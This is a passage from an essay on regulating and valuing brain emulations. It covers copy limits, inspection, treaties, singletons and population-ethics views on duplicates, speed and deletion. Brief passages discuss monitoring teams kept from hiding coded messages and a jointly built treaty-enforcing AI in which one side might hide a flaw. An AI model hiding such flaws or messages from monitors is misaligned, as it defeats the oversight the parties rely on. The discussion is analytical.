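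An inspector clever enough for the job might matter morally. If it is an emulation, every inspection starts a copy and then either deletes it or erases part of its life. Shulman imagines a state with as many as one police copy for each of the other residents. At that ratio, a country that had cut its engineers to 625,000 might need up to 625,000 copies of a police officer to watch them.

The search is also far more intrusive for a copy than for the company. The inspector that reads the company's files can read Hanne's mind, because her mind is one of the files. Bostrom and Shulman think protective rules may have to cover even harms that take place entirely in private thought, because a powerful mind could create other minds within its own thoughts and mistreat them. They call this "mind crime".

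The inspector's forgetting doesn't protect Hanne from a bad law. If a government made disloyalty a crime, the inspector could read her opinions, report only that it had found an offence, forget the details and still have her arrested. Her protection depends on courts and voters keeping the list of crimes short.

### One country on its own

Copies can move as easily as files. Suppose one country charges $1,000 a year per copy and its neighbour charges nothing. Engineers then cost $2,000 in the first country and $1,000 in the second, so firms send their drawings across the border. The total rises back towards 10 million, and the first country loses its engineers and its tax revenue. It could tax imported work, but a finished bridge design doesn't show whether a copy made it or which country she ran in.

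Hanson called such places "free wage zones" and concluded that preventing them would require global governance. Hughes agreed, though he disagreed with Hanson about nearly everything else. Bostrom and Shulman warn the most conscientious countries and companies against adopting rules so burdensome that they fall behind everyone else. They would prefer several to act together. When they wrote, they also thought it was too early to call for any government regulation.

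A total ban has the same difficulty. Hanson argued in 1994 that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only delay uploads, because somebody would develop them in another country. He thought the delay would do harm, because computers would keep improving and the change would come more suddenly. If the running cost halved three times during a ban, to $125, the engineers' market would jump to 640 million copies when the ban ended, instead of 10 million. Hanson also expected cheaper hardware to give the first few people scanned a bigger lead over everyone else. He thought people might copy themselves secretly even under a world government.

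The nearest precedent is the ban on human reproductive cloning, which means making a baby with the same genes as an existing person. Scientists in Scotland announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Within a year the Council of Europe had opened a treaty against cloning humans for signature, and dozens of countries have since passed their own bans. The United Nations couldn't agree on a binding treaty, because some governments wanted to ban cloning embryos for research as well and others didn't. The General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead in 2005. The US House of Representatives passed bills for a federal ban in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate passed neither.

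Nobody has shown that a cloned human baby exists. A company called Clonaid announced one in December 2002 but never produced any evidence. The prohibition on human cloning therefore seems to have held for almost thirty years, even though it has large gaps and nobody inspects private laboratories. It also shows that governments can act before a technology works on humans, which is encouraging for anyone who wants rules on emulation before the first scan.

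But these bans have hardly been tested. Cloning is unreliable in animals, and a doctor who tried it on humans would risk miscarriages and sick children. Success would produce an ordinary baby, who needs a mother and some twenty years of upbringing, so no country would get rich by allowing it, whereas a copied engineer would start earning on the first day. There are no known human clones even in places without a ban, which suggests that low demand and medical risk have done much to prevent cloning. Cloning bans also set the number at zero, so they have not required any government to choose between 625,000 and 2.5 million copies or to keep a count.

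### From treaties to a single authority

If rival countries can't each maintain a limit alone, they might maintain one together, provided that each can check on the others. To show how, Shulman imagines two states that distrust each other, each run by copies from a different superorganism. Each state supplies copies to joint monitoring teams, which inspect both territories.

The teams run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and every member can examine what the team sees and hears. Each member has an independent way to warn the outside world of a violation, but the messages must be public and too short to hide a code. The teams regularly return to an earlier saved state, so what they learn about a country's defences can't help anyone attack it. With these safeguards, a country that would never let foreign inspectors into its military computers might admit the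 teams.

Bostrom and Shulman discuss a related idea, the "treaty bot", an AI system that the parties build to enforce an agreement. If they build it jointly, the more skilled side might hide a flaw that the other can't detect. The less skilled side could design it instead and let the other inspect it, but may not be able to build one good enough. Shulman's teams have a similar weakness, because both sides have to trust the program the teams run in. Neither scheme helps countries agree on a number, and Bostrom and Shulman think AI will be more useful for enforcing agreements than for reaching them.

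Shulman expects that if enough superorganisms joined such an arrangement, it would amount to a singleton. A singleton could leave most things alone, so long as nobody could defy it on the matters it controlled. Hughes, summarising Bostrom, says it could be a democratic or despotic world government, a superintelligent AI or even a moral code that everyone follows.

The argument that only a singleton can hold a limit starts from the cost of obeying one. In the engineers example, free copying produces a gain of $10 billion a year, which is the value of the copies' work minus the cost of running them. With 2.5 million copies the gain is $7.5 billion, and with 625,000 it is about $4.4 billion. A rich country could easily accept losing a quarter of the gain in a single year. But if its rival reinvests the difference in more hardware, and economies double in weeks or months, the stricter country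 soon faces the same pressure to give up its limit as one that bans superorganisms. On this view, anyone exempt from a limit eventually outgrows those who obey it.

The argument's strength depends on those growth rates. At today's rates, a country that gave up a little income to limit copying could keep the limit for decades, as countries keep expensive labour and environmental laws. A treaty between the few countries that can make advanced chips might also be enough while copies still need many of those chips. Shulman sees a deadline for creating a single authority, because nobody could bring people and copies back under one once they had spread through space. He also fears that competition could change the copies' values before they managed to create such an authority.

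The same methods could keep a tyranny in power. Dictators have always depended on soldiers who might refuse to shoot and officials who might change sides, and dictators eventually die. Shulman points out that a state could staff its army, bureaucracy and police with billions of copies of one loyal mind, and replace each copy with a fresh one before its loyalty could weaken. He says this could protect a liberal constitution, or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Bostrom and Shulman add that a despot with such followers would have less need to consider what the public or even other powerful people want. They recommend that several groups in society jointly supervise any automated police or military force, and that people avoid making too many permanent choices early.

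That advice is hard to combine with a firm limit on copies. A limit works because nobody can get around it, and the police who enforce it could also stop people from campaigning to change it. If the authority chose 625,000 when it should have chosen 10 million, or none, the mistake could last as long as the authority did.

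## How many copies ought there to be?

An authority can pick the wrong number of copies only if some numbers are better than others. Whether 10 million Hannes would be a better outcome than 625,000 is a question for population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. The answer doesn't follow from what copies earn, what owners want or what inspectors can enforce. Theories in this field usually start from a count of lives or experiences, which is difficult to make with copies.

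### Does an exact duplicate add anything?

Suppose the laboratory runs two Hannes in identical virtual offices, with no outside randomness, so that they never diverge. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether there are then two streams of experience or only one. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification. (He sets aside whether there are two persons, since one person might have two identical experiences at once.)

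Bostrom argues for Duplication mostly from what follows if it is false. Suppose an operator is about to copy a Hanne who is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the second run adds no pain, so suffering is no reason against starting it, or a million more. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing someone could become less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists elsewhere.

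The universe may also be infinite, in which case random processes have probably produced every possible human brain state somewhere. If identical experiences count only once, as Unification holds, every possible human experience would then already exist, and nobody could cause or prevent any pain. Bostrom takes this as a reason to reject Unification. Bruno (2008) called that step "wishful thinking" on a mailing list, and an unwelcome conclusion can still be correct. But Unification would also undermine the evidence that the universe is infinite. In an infinite universe, some astronomers measure the temperature of space wrongly. A reading is good evidence because many more observers get the right value than the wrong one. Unification doesn't count the duplicates, so right readings would be no more common than wrong ones.

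On the other side, Zuboff (1990) imagines in *One Self* that you and your duplicate lie unconscious next to each other while someone swaps your bodies bit by bit. No single swap seems to move you to the other bed, yet by the end you seem to have changed places. He concludes that one person had both bodies all along. Bostrom replies that there can be two streams of experience throughout, regardless of which stream we assign to which bed.

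A better argument for Unification starts from the view that makes emulation plausible. Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, points out that if consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, the number of machines doing the processing arguably shouldn't matter. It's also hard to say how many machines there are, because one could regard a single computer as several by mentally dividing every wire lengthwise. *Functionalism and the Number of Minds* raises a related problem. It argues that, under functionalism, duplicating a mind leaves more than the two minds most people would count, because one can describe a third functional system alongside the original pair.

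Bostrom argues that a sheet of insulation along a wire creates a second stream of experience, but an imaginary line does not. Without insulation, current blocked in the upper half of the wire would flow through the lower half, so the halves work as one computer. Insulation lets the halves respond to different inputs, and the second stream begins once they are able to behave differently, even if they never do.

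This would affect a data centre that runs each Hanne on two machines in case one fails. On Bostrom's account, if the machines pool their results after every basic operation, there is one Hanne. If they run separately for an hour and then compare results, there are two during that hour. Bostrom also argues that the count may not be a whole number, because a computer with unreliable parts could produce, say, 0.85 of a stream. There would then be less of the experience, just as there is less pain when one patient hurts instead of two, but it would not feel fainter to the person.

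Duplication looks like the safer assumption. An operator who wrongly accepts it will refuse to start some painful runs that would have added no harm, while one who wrongly rejects it may create pain a million times over. Bostrom and Shulman also accept duplication for two runs of the same program.

The disagreement mostly disappears once copies diverge. *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness* (2023) describes a man and his replica who do identical experiments, except that one sees a 0 and the other a 1. Even that difference should subtly change their moods and later behaviour. On either view, they now have two different experiences, and the Hanne in the Oslo office and the Hanne on the building site likewise count as two.

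### Is the thousandth Hanne worth as much as the first?

Two experiences might still be worth less than twice as much as one. Kent imagines a group of 21-year-olds who are about to die, but whose brains can be scanned in time. A computer cut off from the rest of the world can run one life for each of them, or run the life of one of them, Alice, over and over. The lives would be equally good, and repeating Alice's would take only one scan. If each run has its own full value, there is no reason to scan the others.

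Kent finds that hard to accept. He distinguishes the view that repeats add nothing from the weaker view that they add less than different lives would. Value usually diminishes because people tire of having more of the same thing, such as oranges, but that reason doesn't apply here because no Alice knows about the other Alices. Fairness may explain part of the intuition, because Alice gets many lives while the people who could have lived instead get none.

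Kent also argues that anyone who discounts exact copies has to discount near copies. Suppose Alice's life is run a thousand times, and in each run a glitch briefly changes the shade of one pixel in her vision at a different moment. It would be odd if this turned worthless repeats into valuable lives. So two copies of Hanne a week apart might also be worth less than two strangers. Kent sees a danger that a rule discounting similar lives might eventually be applied to biological people with similar jobs and habits.

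Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill from work with Christian Tarsney, turns the idea into a formula. Similar experiences share a region in a space of possible experiences. The value of a region rises with the welfare in it, but ever more slowly, towards a ceiling. A simplified example in the draft uses the curve

value = x / (x + 1)

where x is the welfare in the region. Suppose each Hanne has a welfare of 10 and we count x in units of 10,000. A thousand Hannes then have a value of 0.5. A hundred copies each of ten very different people, with the same welfare, have a value of about 0.91. On this curve the second Hanne adds almost as much as the first, but the thousandth adds only about a quarter as much. An authority that accepted the view would scan more people before it made many more Hannes.

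The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from identical lives to varied ones can make some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill, in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, replies that the same objection applies to any view that values art or nature for its own sake. He adds that most people wouldn't choose to relive their single best moment forever. The second reply is more persuasive, although a person who chooses a varied life enjoys that variety, while no single copy of Hanne would enjoy the variety across all the copies' lives.

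Suffering is a bigger problem. By default, the draft treats good and bad experiences alike, so each further Hanne in the same torment would add less badness than the last, which is close to the conclusion that made Unification hard to believe. MacAskill leaves the treatment of suffering open but suggests a version in which all bad experiences count as one type. This avoids calling varied torments worse than uniform ones, but the millionth torment would still add less than the first unless the formula for suffering has no upper limit. *The reified referent* raises a separate concern that valuing variety can push towards a wider range of feelings, which is risky for anyone who cares most about reducing suffering.

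### A thousand good lives or a hundred thousand thin ones

Now suppose the copies differ enough for each to count fully. A fixed amount of hardware can run 1,000 copies with a welfare of 10 each, or 100,000 with a welfare of 0.2 each. A welfare of zero means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, so even the 100,000 copies have lives slightly worth living.

| View | 1,000 copies | 100,000 copies | Better outcome |
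|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 10,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 copies |
| Average welfare | 10 | 0.2 | 1,000 copies |
| Person-affecting | Nobody yet to benefit | Nobody yet to benefit | Depends on people who already exist |

On the total view, the 100,000 thin lives are twice as good as the thousand good ones. The obvious objection is that this leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that however good the lives in one population are, enough lives barely worth living would be better. Enough thin lives can even outweigh torment. A thousand copies at −10 and 150,000 at 0.2 also total 20,000, so on the total view they too are better than the thousand good lives.

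This conclusion is surprisingly hard to reject. Leaving hardware aside, we can start with the 1,000 copies at welfare 10, raise each to 10.1, and add 99,000 copies at 0.05. The original copies are better off and the new ones have lives worth living, so this doesn't seem worse. If we then give all 100,000 copies a welfare of 0.2, the total and the average both rise and the inequality disappears, which seems better. Anyone who accepts both steps has to prefer the 100,000 copies at 0.2 to the original 1,000 at 10. Parfit called this the Mere Addition Paradox.

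In his draft, MacAskill rejects both steps in cases where they reduce variety. But diminishing value alone doesn't reverse the ranking here, because even if all the copies fall into one region, 20,000 units of welfare are still worth more than 10,000. He therefore also assumes that barely good experiences can fill only a small part of the space. He offers some independent support for this, such as that a flash of creative insight can't be barely good, but he also says he makes the assumption partly to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who doesn't mind that conclusion has less reason to accept the assumption.

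The total view doesn't always favour the most copies, because every life takes some hardware before it is worth living at all. Suppose there are 100,000 units of hardware, and a copy with h units has a welfare of

(49√h − 40) / 45

This invented curve gives both numbers in the example, 10 for a copy with 100 units and 0.2 for a copy with one. Total welfare is highest at about 37,500 copies, each with a welfare of about 0.9, and falls to zero at about 150,000 copies. If copies kept dividing the hardware for as long as anyone would be even slightly glad to exist, their number would approach 150,000. So even someone who wants to maximize total welfare would want to limit the number of copies.

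On the average view, the thousand copies are much better than the 100,000. One copy with all the hardware would be better still, with a welfare of about 343 on the same curve. More seriously, the view can imply that adding a tormented copy is better than adding happy ones. Starting from 1,000 copies with a welfare of 10 each, adding one tormented copy at −10 lowers the average to 9.98, while adding 100 happy copies at 8 lowers it to 9.82.

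*Population ethics and the value of variety* suggests that averaging appeals to people partly because they find it hard to care much more about a hundred identical universes than about one. If that is right, it is more sensible to discount repetition directly, since averaging also penalises a happy newcomer who is unlike anyone else.

On a strict person-affecting view, all that matters about a choice is whether it is better or worse for people who exist anyway. Before anyone starts a copy, neither population has a claim to exist, so the choice depends on how it affects the living Hanne, the customers and the neighbours. Once the thousand copies are running, they count too. Dividing their hardware among 100,000 would leave each of them 9.8 worse off, and the newcomers' gains wouldn't make up for it. If the 100,000 had started first, nobody could shut down 99,000 of them without harming them.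 The right number on this view therefore depends heavily on how many copies somebody has already started.

The view is hardest to defend when the new lives would be bad. If a good life doesn't count in favour of starting a copy, a miserable life shouldn't count against it, so the strict view gives no reason not to start a thousand copies at −10. Shulman and Bostrom object that it also gives us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. But *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that this objection doesn't refute everyone who thinks that creating happy people is neutral, because they can think so without claiming that an action is good only if it makes some particular person better off.

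Many philosophers drawn to this family of views therefore adopt an asymmetry, in which bad lives count against creation but good ones don't count for it. If one copy in a thousand turns out miserable, starting 100,000 copies creates a hundred bad lives that count and 99,900 good ones that don't, so the right number is zero unless existing people gain a great deal. Shulman and Bostrom mention a milder version that lets good lives offset bad ones, as long as the total doesn't fall below zero. That version would permit the 100,000 copies if the misery was rare and not too severe.

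### Fewer copies, more years

An operator could use the same machines to run a thousand copies at human speed or ten copies at a hundred times that speed. In one calendar year, each slow copy would live one year and each fast copy would live a hundred, for a total of a thousand years of experience either way.

On the total view, extra copies and extra speed are equally good if they add the same number of years and every year is equally good. Shulman and Bostrom expect extra speed to get disproportionately expensive near the limits of the technology, so beyond some point spending the same money on extra copies would add more years. People with person-affecting views have a reason to prefer speed, because the additional years can go to copies who already exist.

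This assumes that welfare should be counted over the years a copy experiences. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same computation in half the time produces the same experience. If calendar time mattered, the fast Hannes would have only ten years' worth of welfare between them, and the slow ones a thousand. That is hard to believe, since a fast Hanne in a virtual city would have the same thoughts and friendships as a slow one and couldn't tell the difference without looking outside.

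How long a life feels is a separate question. Mogensen notes in *Welfare and felt duration* that a minute can feel much longer or shorter than it is, and that digital people might differ greatly from us in this. A dull afternoon may drag without containing more thoughts than a lively one, so an authority that rewarded felt duration would have to avoid rewarding boredom. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* still lists as an open question whether objective or subjective duration determines the value of an experience.

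If a year is worth the same in either case, there are some practical reasons to prefer the ten long lives. A person who lives for a century can raise a family or finish a cathedral, while a thousand Hannes with a year each would all spend their first months getting used to being copies. But speed also separates Hanne from biological people, because at a hundred times human speed she would wait more than an hour and a half for a friend to finish a one-minute remark.

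### What ends when a copy ends?

The operator who starts 24,000 copies of Hannes a day and deletes each after half an hour also uses a fixed amount of hardware, enough to run 500 copies at a time. Whether that is worse than running the same 500 copies for years depends on how deletion affects them.

If deletion is death, the operator kills nearly 8.8 million people a year. If a death is also bad in itself, apart from the future it takes away, but only as bad as one good hour is good, then a pleasant life of half an hour is worse than no life by the value of half a good hour. The same harm would hardly matter in a life of fifty years. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that such copies would be mature in mind but very young, and capable of living for a long time. If dying young is a serious loss, each copy has an especially strong claim to the resources it needs to go on living. An operator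 can't meet that claim for 24,000 new copies a day, and would have to start far fewer.

If deletion is only a loss of recent memory, the policy looks much more acceptable. Each copy loses half an hour, as Hanne might under sedation. Repetition then does little harm unless the half-hours are unpleasant, since forgetting pain afterwards doesn't prevent it. This view fits a copy who does one errand for a Hanne who lives on, but it fits a permanent workforce of half-hour copies badly. A sedated patient wakes up and carries on with her life, whereas the operator always restarts the file from ten on Tuesday morning. If no other Hanne is running, nobody ever reaches Wednesday, so nobody is left with a gap in her memory.

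On the intermediate view, deletion gets worse as the copy diverges, so ending a Hanne after ten years is far worse than ending her after half an hour. This seems closest to the truth about what the world loses, but an operator could keep every deletion minor by deleting each copy before she diverged much. Any rule based on divergence would therefore also have to count what the copy could have had if she had continued.

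Saving a copy's last state might make its deletion less final. For the most advanced AI systems now in use, Bostrom and Shulman recommend permanently storing the full state of each instance when it ends, or at least enough information to reconstruct it. They suggest spending perhaps 0.1 percent of the running budget on this. Storing full states of Hanne would be too expensive. By the crude scaling from the mouse, each would take more than 1,200 terabytes, and a day's copies would take about 29 million terabytes. Keeping the template, the drawings she saw and any random numbers would take far less storage. But to recover her that way, the operator would have to run her half-hour again, and if Duplication is true and the half-hour was miserable, she would suffer it a second time.

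For the same hardware and the same hours of experience, longer lives are at least as good for the copies on all three answers, provided the hours are equally pleasant. But a Hanne who is always fresh from a good night's sleep may enjoy her half-hour more than a tired Hanne enjoys her afternoon. The difference would have to be large to justify ending 24,000 copies a day. The operator also gets more work out of fresh copies, so it shouldn't be the one to measure that difference.

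### The 99.99 percent compromise

The resources could also go to beings other than copies. Shulman and Bostrom consider "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more welfare out of a given amount of resources than any human can. On the total view, all resources should go to them, even if humanity dies out. Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent and humans get 0.01 percent.

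On the total view, this compromise is about 99.99 percent as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think it may also be more than 90 percent as good for humans as having everything themselves, since digital minds would make the world astronomically rich. People who disagree about ethics could accept it as a hedge against being wrong, or to avoid a fight.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the paper doesn't explain the 90 percent figure. Presumably, extra wealth matters less to people who already have plenty, but the figure depends heavily on how much less. If every tenfold increase in wealth adds the same amount to a person's welfare, cutting humanity's share to a ten-thousandth removes four of those increases. People would keep 90 percent of their welfare only if full ownership had put them forty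 increases above zero, with 10⁴⁰ times the wealth at which life becomes worth living. If welfare instead has a ceiling, and a modest fortune gets a person halfway there, full ownership would need to be worth only about 90,000 of those fortunes per person. The critic adds that Bostrom had suggested elsewhere that rich humans might find new and expensive ways to live extremely well.

The critic's complaint about confusing one being's large claim with many beings' combined claims applies here too. The paper defines a super-beneficiary as an individual who is unusually efficient at turning resources into welfare, but it lists fast reproduction as the first way to become one. A million Hannes may have more welfare than a thousand humans because there are more of them. That doesn't make any Hanne more efficient, or even show that the group is.

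I don't think this defeats the compromise, because the paper has other routes that do concern efficiency, such as cheaper living and more intense pleasure. But it matters for copies, because on the figures given earlier, a Hanne on today's chips would use about $2 million of electricity a year, and that money would keep a great many biological people alive. Until hardware is vastly cheaper, the total view would favour the biological people.

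In their later list, Bostrom and Shulman suggest three minimum shares for humans, and they are less confident in each than in the one before. The first is that everyone should have access to at least a fantastically good life. The second is that everyone should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, which comes to about 0.0008 percent for eight billion people. The third is that humanity as a whole should control a significant fraction, for example 10 percent. The 0.01 percent in the compromise is a thousandth of that, so it is much less than they think humans could plausibly claim.

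A similar split doesn't settle the choice between the thousand copies and the hundred thousand. Giving 1 percent of the hardware to thin lives would replace ten of the good lives with 1,000 thin ones. The total would rise only from 10,000 to 10,100, while the average would fall from 10 to about 5. Humans who want a good future for themselves can be satisfied with a small share of a very large sum. But people who object to thin lives think each one added makes the outcome worse, so dividing the hardware doesn't resolve their objection.
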